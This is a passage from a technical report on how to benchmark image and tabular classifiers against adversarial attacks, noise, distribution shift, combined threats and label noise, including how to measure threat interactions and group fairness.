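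But even 18.50% was too high. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack on the same model from 30 random starting points and got 7.40%. They now print a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the gradient-based result by more than 0.2 points, because an attack that uses less information about the model shouldn't do better.

### Attacks that know the defence

An adaptive attack is one that someone designs after studying a particular defence. It is necessary because a defence can stop a standard attack without removing the weakness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the best-known case, gradient masking, in which a model hides the gradients that an attack would follow. How to adapt the attack depends on the defence. For models that behave randomly, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step, which reduced one model's robust accuracy from a reported 40.8% to 18.2%. *Evaluating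 the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded against that defence at most 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85%.

Laboratories testing different defences can't run the same adaptive attack, but they can follow the same procedure. Organisers could give the attackers the model, its code and a fixed amount of computing time, and require them to publish the attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that also includes running several different attacks and checking that each has stopped improving. The organisers should then rerun the attack, since adaptive attacks can contain bugs too. RobustBench lists the AutoAttack result and the lowest known result in separate columns, so readers can compare defences on the standard test and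 still see when another attack does better.

AutoAttack can also be too strong to tell models apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that it pushed nearly all models without special training below 10% accuracy, so the study used weaker attacks instead. Keeping AutoAttack and reducing the perturbation budget would be better, because a model may score well against a weak attack only because the attack missed perturbations that would have fooled it.

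### Average, probable and worst cases

For the same set of allowed changes, a test with random noise measures the average case and an attack measures the worst case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, study an intermediate measure called probabilistic robustness, which is the chance that the model is still right after a random change $\delta$:

$$\text{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

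Suppose a model correctly classifies a picture after 995 out of every 1,000 random changes. Its average-case score for that picture is 0.995. A probabilistic test with tolerance $\rho$ passes the picture if $\text{PR}(x)$, the proportion of random changes classified correctly, is at least $1-\rho$, so the picture passes at a tolerance of 1% and fails at 0.1%. The model fails a worst-case test, because an adversary needs only one of the bad changes. The specification for a probabilistic test must state the distribution of the changes, the tolerance and the number of draws. The number of draws matters because a model that is right on all 300 draws could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

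PRBench compares 13 training methods. The table shows results in percent for four of them, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount up to the stated limit. The two noise columns show how often, across all test pictures, the model is right both before and after the noise is added. This equals its clean accuracy multiplied by its average probabilistic robustness.

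| Training method | Clean accuracy | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| On randomly altered pictures | 94.2 | 93.3 | 66.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 83.8 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 46.3 |
| AT-PR, an adversarial method aimed at random noise | 86.4 | 86.1 | 82.4 | 44.0 |

Training on random noise helps against random noise but does nothing against AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, by contrast, improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but for mild noise that depends on which pictures are counted. They average only over pictures the model originally got right, reasoning that a model can't be meaningfully robust on a picture it already gets wrong. By that measure, adversarial training scores 99.6% and ordinary training 97.6%. But a hospital has to handle all its pictures, and over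 all of them ordinary training scores nine points higher at the lower noise level. At the higher level, adversarial training scores far higher by either measure. A benchmark should count every test picture in all three kinds of score, as robust accuracy already does.

### Testing a method or testing a model

Testing robustness to label noise requires retraining models, so the results describe a training method. Results under corruption, shift and attack describe a particular model, so putting both kinds in one table row can be misleading. PRBench evaluates training methods, because Zhang and colleagues trained all 229 of its models, while RobustBench evaluates finished models that developers submit.

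Organisers could accept only training methods. Every test would then apply to every entrant, and the organisers would know what each model had trained on. But testing four levels of label noise with three random draws each would take 12 training runs per method. In PRBench, one pass through the training data took 3 seconds with ordinary training, 30 with PGD and 160 with AT-PR, so 12 AT-PR runs would take about as long as 640 ordinary ones with the same number of passes. This rule would also exclude the large pretrained models that many people use.

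Accepting only finished models takes much less compute, but the benchmark then can't test label noise or poisoning. A compromise is to keep a pretrained model fixed and train only a new last layer on noisy labels. This takes little compute and is a realistic test for a hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records. However, it can't show how errors in the original training data affected the model, and it requires access to the model's internal features.

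The best arrangement is two tracks with the same test data. In the method track, developers submit training code, and the organisers run it on clean and noisy labels and test the resulting models against everything else. In the model track, developers submit a finished model, and the organisers leave its label noise result blank. They shouldn't fill that blank with an average or rank the two tracks together. Models from the method track can also appear in the model track to help readers compare the two.

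### Rankings that change with strength

Testing each threat at only one strength can give the wrong ranking of methods. Li, Hong and colleagues used more than 20 methods to train networks on clean and slightly noisy digits, then tested the networks at higher noise levels. For each method, they took the three models that did best at level 4. With a small network, CAD scored 94.1% at level 4 and Mixup, which trains on blends of pictures, scored 93.2%. CAD then fell behind Mixup, with 78.7% against 84.1% at level 5 and 58.6% against 69.2% at level 6. The difference at level 4 is within the variation between runs, but the difference at level 6 is not. With a larger network, the order changed in the opposite direction, though those results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

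Strong tests can't replace mild ones either. Networks trained on clean and strongly rotated digits sometimes did worse on slightly rotated digits than networks trained without any rotation. Training on pictures with the strongest simulated low light even reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

Dünkel and colleagues found the same problem in a study of more than 40 ImageNet classifiers. As pictures came to look more like paintings, a standard vision transformer went from beating the other architectures to trailing them. With a cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same, but many failures occurred suddenly around a strength of 1.5, possibly because models began to predict "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That prediction is arguably correct, so organisers should stop increasing the strength before the original label becomes debatable.

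For attacks, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the whole range of budgets at once. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change $d(x)$ that makes the model fail on a picture, with $d(x)=0$ if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of pictures that need a larger change:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\big[d(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

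If the smallest changes that make a model misclassify five pictures are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 (in units of 1/255), its robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255. A single attack may miss the smallest change, so Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and kept the smallest change that any of them found. They used 17 models to decide how much computation each attack should get and 13 others to check the result.

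Rankings changed a lot with the size of the budget. Under an ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over the tested range, and under an ℓ∞ budget, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The instability may matter less for strong ℓ∞ attacks, since Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of models change order above the standard budget. Rankings also depended on the type of budget. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under an ℓ∞ budget was in the bottom half under the three other types they tested.

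The combined attack can't replace AutoAttack entirely. It was weaker by 0.2 points on average at the standard ℓ∞ budgets, and all its components rely on gradients, so it may overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients. A sensible specification uses the combined attack for the curve and AutoAttack as a check at one or two budgets. More searching can only lower a curve, so the evaluator can save computing time by stopping if a new model's curve after a short search is already below an established model's full curve.

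### Comparing strengths across threats

Curves solve the problem within each threat, but readers of a combined benchmark may also compare threats with each other, and there is no basis for treating $\varepsilon=8/255$ as equal to corruption severity 3. Muthukumar and colleagues show how poorly the scales match. They applied noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation to a photograph of a rose hip, changing some colour values by 240/255, which is 30 times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The photograph still obviously showed a rose hip, but another change of the same size turned it into a picture of something else.

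Organisers can match threats by human judgement. They show people altered pictures and find the strength of each change at which, say, 95% of people still give the original answer. This sets a sensible upper limit for each threat, but it doesn't make the threats equally hard for a model. It also takes a lot of work and makes little sense for tables of income and age. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a computed substitute that measures how far a change moves a picture towards training pictures of other classes. Blur and noise then score low even when they change many pixels, but the measure is only as good as the training pictures near each example. Neural networks trained to imitate human judgements of similarity are another substitute, but adversaries can fool them too.

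Organisers could instead choose strengths that do equal damage to a reference model. Mean corruption error uses a related idea when it divides a model's errors by AlexNet's. However, the strengths chosen would depend on the reference model. In the PRBench results above, noise of up to 0.12 lowers the ordinary network's score by 50 points and the PGD-trained network's by four, so an equally harmful attack would need a very different budget for each. The choice of reference even affects which strengths count as mild. A network trained from scratch and one built on CLIP were equally accurate on clean digits, but their accuracy differed by more than 40 points when Li, Hong and colleagues added the lowest level of noise.

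The most meaningful way to set the strength of noise and shift is by how often each level occurs in use. If 5% of the pictures in a clinic's records have at least a certain amount of blur, the benchmark can test that amount and label it a one-in-twenty case. This doesn't work for adversaries, because they choose their attacks and may attack more often once they find a weakness. Past frequency is also a poor guide to conditions at a new clinic.

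The safest choice is to publish a separate curve for each threat without claiming that points on different curves are equivalent. The organisers can use human judgement to set the upper end of each curve, and records from real use to decide which levels of noise and shift to test most carefully. How much each threat damages reference models can still guide readers, provided the organisers show at least one ordinary model and one adversarially trained model.

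## Testing threats in combination

A separate curve for each threat doesn't show how a model performs when threats coincide. A clinic may receive a blurred photograph that someone has altered and that came from an unfamiliar camera. A model that handles each problem alone could still fail on that photograph.

Many studies test several threats without combining them. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), for example, tests models on clean images, on five kinds of corruption and under two attacks, and reports each condition separately. These results are enough to rank models on each threat, but measuring an interaction between threats requires a joint test, which applies two or more threats to the same input.

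### Measuring an interaction

Here is an invented example. A model is 95% accurate on clean pictures, 88% on blurred ones, 55% under attack, and 49.5% when an adversary attacks the blurred pictures. Write $L_{00}$ for the loss with neither threat, $L_{10}$ for blur alone, $L_{01}$ for the attack alone and $L_{11}$ for both. The additive interaction is

$$I=L_{11}-L_{10}-L_{01}+L_{00}$$

The four losses are 50.5, 12, 45 and 5 points, so $I$ is −1.5. Blur alone lowers accuracy by 7 points and the attack alone lowers it by 40, so accuracy under both would be 48% if the two effects added. The model's actual accuracy is slightly higher, at 49.5%.

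The evaluator could instead multiply the shares of accuracy that survive each threat:

$$95\%\times\frac{88}{95}\times\frac{55}{95}\approx 50.9\%$$

The model now does slightly worse than predicted, so the threats seem to weaken each other on one scale and reinforce each other on the other. On the probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used to straighten their lines, the prediction is only 37%, so the combination looks very mild.

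Results for individual pictures can resolve this. Suppose 1.5% of the pictures fail under both blur alone and the attack alone, and the combination causes no further failures. Adding the losses counts these pictures twice, which explains all of the −1.5. Multiplying predicts an overlap of 2.9%, about what chance would produce if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. Neither calculation shows that blur made the attack more or less effective on any picture.

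But the same four accuracies could also arise if 3.5% of the pictures failed under each threat alone and another 2% failed only under the combination. Those new failures are the clearest evidence of an interaction, and a benchmark should report how common they are. The evaluator can count them for blur but not for pictures from a new hospital, which have no undamaged version, and must then rely on the four accuracies.

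The additive scale is the best default because it counts the extra mistakes a clinic has to deal with. When the damage is large, however, it can predict an impossible accuracy. If two threats each cut accuracy from 95% to 40%, it predicts −15% for the two together. Organisers should therefore publish all four accuracies, name the main scale before they see the results, and give the multiplicative result beside it. They should not claim that threats reinforce each other unless both scales agree or the results for individual pictures show it.

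Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. With 1,000 different pictures in each of the four settings, the 95% interval for $I$ in this example is about ±5 points. If the evaluator uses the same 1,000 pictures in all four settings and no new failures occur, the interval shrinks to about ±0.75 points.

Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, a framework for testing combinations of input changes, use a multiplication rule with a statistical test. If accuracy is 90% under one change and 80% under another, they predict 72% under both. They then compare the observed accuracy $\hat r_\sigma$ in each setting $\sigma$ with the prediction $r_\sigma$, using $n$ test inputs:

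$$\chi^2=\sum_{\sigma}\frac{(\hat r_\sigma-r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1-r_\sigma)/n}$$

A large total is evidence that the changes don't act independently. However, their rule multiplies raw accuracies, so it counts the model's errors on clean pictures twice. One of their models, which detects objects in driving scenes, scores 82.2% on clean pictures. If two changes had no effect on its accuracy, the rule would still predict 68%. Dividing by clean accuracy, as in the example above, fixes this.

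The test result also depends heavily on sample size. For the 1.4-point gap in the example, the statistic is 0.8 with 1,000 pictures, which is below the usual threshold of 3.84 for a single setting, but 8.4 with 10,000. The size of an interaction is therefore more useful to a reader than whether a test detected it.

One real threat can strengthen or weaken another. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) cite evidence that poisoning a model's training data makes it easier to find out whose records the data contain. They also cite a case in which planting a hidden trigger in a model made the model harder to copy.

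### Who moves first

The order of the threats can change the result. Let $N$ be random noise and $\delta$ a change within the adversary's budget. If the adversary sees the noisy picture before altering it, the loss on that picture is

$$\mathbb{E}_N\Big[\max_{\delta}\ell\big(h(N(x)+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

If the adversary has to act first and knows only what kind of noise will follow, it is

$$\max_{\delta}\mathbb{E}_N\Big[\ell\big(h(N(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

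When the noise is simply added to the picture, an adversary who acts after the noise can do at least as much damage as one who acts before it. Suppose half the pictures get one pattern of static and half get another, and each pattern needs a different alteration to fool the model. An adversary who sees the pattern always succeeds, while one who has to guess succeeds half the time. An adversary who doesn't expect noise may succeed even less often, because the static can spoil an alteration designed for a clean picture.

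The right order depends on the situation. The dishonest dermatologist edits a saved image after the camera has blurred it, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a road sign acts before the picture is taken. People who post fake photographs online also act first, because the platform resizes and compresses the files afterward. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) builds such processing into the attack and finds that ordinary laboratory tests substantially overestimate how robust detectors of AI-made media are.

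Knowing about a distribution shift matters more to adversaries who prepare an attack in advance, for example by designing a single sticker to put on every road sign or by poisoning the training data. Adversaries who compute a new alteration for each picture account for the shift automatically, because they are working on the shifted picture. Some adversaries can also choose where to attack. If a fraudster can submit claims through any of five hospitals, the relevant result is the model's accuracy at the hospital where it is least accurate, not its average across all five.

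The order of changes matters even when one adversary makes them all. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.4, adding 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.9, but multiplying first gives 0.8. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that combines small pixel changes with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The attack adjusts the strength of each change to raise the model's loss, and learns the order in which to make them. Compared with a random order, the learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

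A benchmark should specify a joint condition as a sequence, such as "a picture from hospital 4, then blur at severity 3, then an attack at 4/255 by someone who sees the blurred picture". With three types of change at six levels each, including "none", there are 216 settings if the order is fixed and 916 if every order is tested. Organisers can usually avoid testing every order by choosing the one that fits the intended use.

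### Attacks on shifted pictures

In *OODRobustBench*, the largest study of attacks on shifted pictures covered here, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models. They took 187 from RobustBench or other published work, and the rest were their own. Nearly all had been trained to resist one kind of attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

The benchmark has 23 "dataset shifts". Eight are natural, four for each dataset, and include new photographs, drawings and objects seen from odd angles. The other 15 are the corruptions from ImageNet-C, which this report counts as noise. For each model, Li and colleagues attacked the original test set, four natural variants and 75 corrupted versions, applying the attack after the shift. Running AutoAttack 80 times per model would have taken too long, so they used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the original test sets, MM5's robust accuracies differed from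 AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average.

They also tried six attacks that most of the models had not trained against. Two were pixel attacks with a larger budget or a different way of measuring the change. The others altered colours, moved pixels around or limited the change using a neural network's measure of how different the picture is. They ran these unforeseen attacks only on the original test pictures, so the results don't cover attacks combined with distribution shift.

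Robust accuracy fell sharply in both kinds of test. The table shows the average loss in points compared with the familiar attack on the original pictures.

| Models trained to resist | Number of models | Loss under dataset shifts | Loss under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 396 | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 239 | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 56 | 27 | 22 |

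The remaining 15 models were trained for other kinds of robustness. Some shifts caused much larger drops than the average. For the first group of models, the drop was 30 points with fog, 32 with changed contrast, and 38 with artistic versions of the CIFAR-10 classes.

Li and colleagues also publish the four accuracies needed to calculate an interaction. The table below applies both calculations to four of their models. On the original pictures, BDM leads the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking and Swin-L leads the ImageNet ℓ∞ ranking. HAT and FBF are two older CIFAR-10 models. "Shifted" is the average over natural shifts and corruptions, weighting each kind equally. All values are percentages.

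| Model | Clean | Shifted | Attacked | Both | Predicted by adding | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 | 53.5 | 57.7 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 | 42.2 | 48.0 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 33.7 |
| Swin-L | 78.9 | 45.8 | 59.8 | 23.6 | 26.7 | 34.7 |

For BDM, HAT and Swin-L, the combination did more damage than either calculation predicted, so attack and shift reinforced each other. Of the pictures BDM classifies correctly without an attack, it still gets 76% of the originals right under attack, but only 58% of the shifted ones. This is probably because the model's confidence is lower on shifted pictures even when it classifies them correctly, so the same attack budget changes its answer more often. FBF is a real case of the problem in the invented example, since its interaction is close to zero when the evaluator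 adds and large when they multiply.

The choice of scale also affects one of the study's main conclusions. Li and colleagues report that models with higher robust accuracy on the original pictures lose more of it under shift. In percentage points, the stronger model, BDM, does lose more under the dataset shifts (26, against 18 for FBF). But it loses a smaller share of its robust accuracy, keeping 63% while FBF keeps 58%.

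### Predicting the joint result

Robust accuracy on the original images often predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones. For most dataset shifts, a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation between models, even without the probit transform. The earlier finding about clean accuracy doesn't imply this, because there is often a trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy did not usefully predict robust accuracy under shift.

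A version of the agreement method may also let an evaluator estimate robust accuracy on shifted pictures without labelling them. In tests on adversarial examples, how often two models agreed on the original pictures predicted how often they agreed on a remade CIFAR-10 test set, with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

But the linear relationships were weaker for several shifts, including static, fog, contrast and artistic pictures, and weaker still when Li and colleagues removed the poorer models. That is a serious limitation for a leaderboard, which mostly has to separate good models from each other. Resistance to a given pixel attack predicted resistance to other pixel attacks fairly well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7. But for CIFAR-10 models trained under the ℓ∞ rule, it barely predicted resistance to attacks that move pixels around.

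Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original pictures. It would reach only 66% under the CIFAR-10 dataset shifts with an ℓ∞ budget, and 43% under those for ImageNet. These figures show how shallow the lines are, but they are not firm limits, because the lines are extended far beyond the models in the study. The best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model was at 70.7%.

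HAT was one of two models that moved a long way in the overall ranking. It fell from 22nd to 57th, largely because Gaussian noise cut its robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average drop of 9. Three other published models trained with the same method didn't have this problem, so it would be wrong to blame the method. The cause is unknown, and a test without joint conditions would not have revealed the drop.

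HE, which combines adversarial training with a different way of representing the classes, rose from 70th to third, but this rise is weak evidence that it handles combined threats well. HE scored 32.4% under attack on shifted pictures, 12 points below BDM. The overall score averages that result with the one for unforeseen attacks on original pictures, where HE did exceptionally well, scoring 46.2% to BDM's 35.8%. A benchmark meant to rank models on combined threats should leave the unforeseen attacks out of the overall score and list them separately.

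Methods designed for one threat did badly on the combination. CARD-Deck, which led RobustBench's corruption leaderboard at the time, had 83.5% accuracy on shifted pictures but only 0.5% when an adversary also attacked them. Combining methods didn't always help. One model trained against several attacks using a technique intended for distribution shift scored 26.2% under attack on shifted pictures, while ordinary adversarial training on the same type of network scored 30.2%. The two versions of Hsiung and colleagues' own defence, which trains on combined alterations, averaged 15.5% and 17.5% against the unforeseen attacks, compared with 27.9% for ordinary adversarial training on a smaller network.

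### When adversarial training helps under shift

Adversaries and shift can also interact during training, because adversarial training changes which features a model relies on. This can help or hurt performance under shift. In Liu and colleagues' results, adversarial training made ConvNeXt-L better on drawings but worse on unusual viewpoints. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out, for a simple case, when each outcome should occur.

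Each example has two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the shortcut agrees with it in a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The values of each feature form two clusters, and the feature is easier to use when the clusters are further apart relative to their spread.

Wang and colleagues train a linear classifier on this data, alter every training example in the direction that hurts the classifier most, and train a second classifier on the altered data. They then compare the two classifiers on the shifted test data. The effect of the alteration depends on the strength of the shortcut, on which feature is easier to use, and on the type of budget:

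- With a moderately reliable shortcut, ℓ∞ changes can improve accuracy under shift, whether the shortcut is somewhat easier or harder to use than the core feature.
- With a very reliable shortcut, ℓ∞ changes can still help if the core feature is easier to use.
- If the shortcut is both very reliable and easier to use, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes can both reduce accuracy under shift.
- ℓ2 changes give no consistent improvement in any of these cases.

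A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the values of both features cluster around −2 and 2, and the shortcut is right in 75% of training examples. The shortcut's average signal is then $(2\times0.75-1)\times2=1$, half that of the core feature. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 to each feature removes 10% of the shortcut's signal but only 5% of the core feature's, so the second classifier relies less on the shortcut. If the shortcut is instead right 95% of the time and the core feature's values cluster around −1 and 1, the same change removes about 6% of the shortcut's signal and 10% of the core feature's. An ℓ2 change mostly affects the feature the classifier relies on more, which is the core feature when the shortcut is moderate.

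Experiments on artificial data broadly matched the theory, even with standard adversarial training, which alters the data again at every step. But the models were linear and the data had only two dimensions. Wang and colleagues did not test real images, partly because it is hard to measure how easily a model can separate their features. The theory is more useful for choosing tests than for predicting how a particular hospital's model will behave.

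A benchmark could test how adversarial training interacts with shortcuts by using Lee and colleagues' artificial shortcut column, whose reliability organisers can vary. At each level of reliability, organisers would train each type of model once normally, once against ℓ2 attacks and once against ℓ∞ attacks. If adversarial training helped when the shortcut was unreliable but hurt when it was reliable, results from a single level would be misleading.

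### Choosing which combinations to run

Testing every combination, which statisticians call a full factorial design, soon becomes impractical. Suppose a benchmark has 76 input settings (clean pictures plus 15 corruptions at five severities), five hospitals and three attack settings (none and two budgets). That makes

$$76\times5\times3=1{,}140$$

evaluations per model. With five levels of label noise and three training runs at each, the benchmark has 15 models to test for every method, and the total rises to 17,100. Two thirds of these evaluations include an attack. If each attack takes 100 steps, the attacks use more than 99% of the computing time. Splitting the results by group needs no further runs, though it does need more test examples.

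A fractional design runs a planned subset of the combinations. If four threats (label noise, corruption, shift and attack) can each be present or absent, the full design has 16 settings. A standard half of the design runs eight of them: no threats, each of the six pairs, and all four threats together. The evaluator can then estimate the average effect of each threat, provided there are no three-way interactions.

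But this design can't separate the effects of all the pairs. The four settings where label noise and corruption are both present or both absent are also the four where shift and attack are both present or both absent. If accuracy is unexpectedly low in those settings, either pair could be responsible. A fractional design can therefore find the threats with the largest average effects in fewer runs, but it measures interactions poorly.

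Pairwise designs come from software testing. They include every pair of levels at least once, such as "severe fog at hospital 3" and "severe fog with the larger attack budget", but not every combination of three. In the example above, 380 settings cover every pair, including pairs with each level of label noise. With three training runs per noise level, the benchmark needs 1,140 evaluations instead of 17,100.

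Pairwise testing works well for software because a crash is obvious and one bad pair of settings is often enough to cause it. A model's accuracy usually falls gradually, and when it is low under one combination of threats, the evaluator can't tell which pair in that combination caused it. Calculating the interaction between two threats requires four results that differ only in those threats, and a pairwise design may not include all four.

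Pairwise designs can also miss failures that occur only when three or four changes are combined. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, tested all 1,296 combinations of four changes at six levels each, in one image task, one language task and two programming tasks. They looked for combinations that do a lot of damage while keeping the input close to the original. A combination qualifies if no other is better on one of these criteria and at least as good on the other.

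Across the four tasks and two measures of closeness for each, 78 of the 170 qualifying results had three or four active changes. Because 87% of all combinations have three or four changes, settings with only one or two qualified at a much higher rate. The share also depended on the measure of closeness. For the same image model, 6 of 27 qualifying settings had three or more changes when the measure compared each picture with its original, and 16 of 27 did when it compared the two collections as a whole.

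TESTNAV searches for these settings with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best settings so far and tries variations on them. In the runs that succeeded, it had to test between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find every qualifying setting. A search like this is good for finding serious failures early, but it saves less testing if the goal is to find all of them.

Another way to save time is to predict the results for larger combinations. For TestifAI, the earlier framework, Arif and colleagues ran every test with one or two changes, then trained a random forest on the results to predict the outcomes of tests with three or four. With three changes, this avoids 125 of the 216 tests, or 58%. They report an overall error below 7%, though in the most severe region the error reached 10.9 points on one task.

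These errors are probably somewhat too low, because the team used some real three-change results to choose the forest's settings. The forest also averages outcomes it has already seen, so it can't predict an accuracy below the worst one in its training data, even when three changes together do more harm than any two. Arif and colleagues recommend adding a few three-change tests where this seems likely. They also say the method doesn't suit gradient-based attacks, which rules it out for the part of a combined benchmark that takes the most computation.

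A small full factorial design is the best core for measuring interactions. It could combine two levels of label noise (none and a realistic rate), three input conditions (clean, blur and static), two hospitals (one familiar and one new), and two attack levels (none and the standard budget). That makes 24 settings, or 72 evaluations with three training runs at each noise level. Evaluators can then calculate each interaction while everything else stays fixed. A model that is already trained needs only 12 evaluations because the label noise applies only during training.

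The organisers can use the remaining computing time to test a random sample of the other settings. If accuracy varies between settings with a standard deviation of 20 points, testing 100 random settings would estimate the average to within about 4 points. It may also reveal a failure like HAT's that nobody thought to look for. If the organisers also search for the worst settings, they should report those results separately, because including them would lower the estimated average.

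## Measuring fairness under noise, shift and attack

Before comparing groups under any condition, organisers have to decide which rates to compare, because a model can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another on the same test data.

### Three measures and a conflict

Suppose a model makes a yes-or-no decision $h(X)$ about each person, where 1 is the positive decision, such as a loan or a diagnosis. Write $A$ for the person's group and $Y$ for the correct label. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive decisions in every group:

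$$\Pr(h(X)=1\mid A=a)=\Pr(h(X)=1\mid A=b)$$

Equalized odds requires the same share among people with the same correct label, for both $y=1$ and $y=0$:

$$\Pr(h(X)=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=\Pr(h(X)=1\mid Y=y,A=b)$$

For $y=1$ this share is the true positive rate (TPR), and for $y=0$ it is the false positive rate (FPR). A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the true positive rates. Worst-group accuracy is

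$$\min_a\Pr(h(X)=Y\mid A=a)$$

Here are invented results for a bank that considers 1,000 loan applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Would default, approved | 50 | 80 |
| Would default, rejected | 450 | 720 |

The bank meets equalized odds exactly, because in both groups it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would default. But it approves 45% of group A and only 24% of group B, so it misses demographic parity by 21 percentage points. Worst-group accuracy is 85%, for group A, even though its approval rate is almost twice that of group B.

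The conflict comes from the base rate $\pi_a$, the share of group $a$ whose correct label is positive. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A group's approval rate is

$$\Pr(h(X)=1\mid A=a)=\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a+(1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a$$

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their approval rates differ by

$$(\pi_a-\pi_b)(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the model approves good and bad applicants at the same rate, which would make it useless. To approve 45% of group B, the bank would need to lend to 450 people, of whom at most 200 would repay. At least 250 of the 800 likely defaulters would then get loans, for an FPR of at least 31%.

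Even a perfect model can fail demographic parity. The task in Adult, a popular fairness dataset of American census records from 1994, is to predict who earns more than $50,000. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, list the base rates as 31% for men and 11% for women, so a model that got every answer right would have a parity gap of 20 points. Closing such a gap usually worsens equalized odds. When Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, forced parity on a model for artificial data, its equalized odds gap rose from about 3 points to 15.

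Adult also shows why worst-group accuracy isn't enough. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard model is 85% accurate overall but 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% for women. The model appears to serve these groups well because few of their members earned over $50,000, so predicting that someone didn't was nearly always right. On a reconstructed version of the data, a stronger model identified 58.0% of White high earners but only 46.5% of Black high earners.

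Equalized odds is a better main measure than demographic parity for most tasks in a combined benchmark. It needs trustworthy test labels, but the benchmark needs those anyway, and it doesn't penalise a model for reflecting a real difference in disease rates between groups. Demographic parity is more useful where organisers can't trust the labels for one group, or where the task is to share out something scarce. In medicine, one kind of error often matters more. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared groups on missed cases for models that look for a disease, and on false all-clears for models that declare an X-ray normal, because both errors can delay treatment.

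Organisers should name the main measure for each task before they see any results. They should also publish the four counts in the bank table for every group under every condition, so that readers can calculate the other measures. A summary such as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, can't replace the counts. As *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out, clinicians make decisions at one threshold, and AUC doesn't show whether groups have equal error rates there.

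### Wrong labels concentrated in one group

Random labelling errors usually do limited damage to fairness. Jackson and colleagues found that the best models for tabular data lost little accuracy with up to 40% of labels flipped at random, and that gaps between groups sometimes grew and sometimes shrank. Errors in a single group were much more harmful. When they applied 30% noise to one group, corrupting about 7% of all labels, the gap in true positive rate grew by 22 points on average.

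Accuracy can hide a large TPR gap. In a task about unemployment, accuracy stayed near 97% while the TPR gap of logistic regression reached 79 points. Only 3% to 4% of the records in that task are for unemployed people, so a model can be about 97% accurate without identifying any of them.

Ceccon and colleagues changed some positive training labels in the disadvantaged group to negative and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows the TPR gap in points for four of their eight tests. The second column shows how well a separate model could guess a person's group from the other data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

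| Data and groups | Guessing the group (AUC) | No flips | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| NIH chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Folktables employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| COMPAS reoffending records, by race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |

If the other columns reveal the group, a model can learn the labelling error as a rule for that group; otherwise it becomes less likely to give anyone a positive decision. On the employment task, the true positive rate fell in both groups, so the gap in the table is small even though both were harmed. In another test, Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing columns one by one and the effect of the flips weakened, which supports this explanation.

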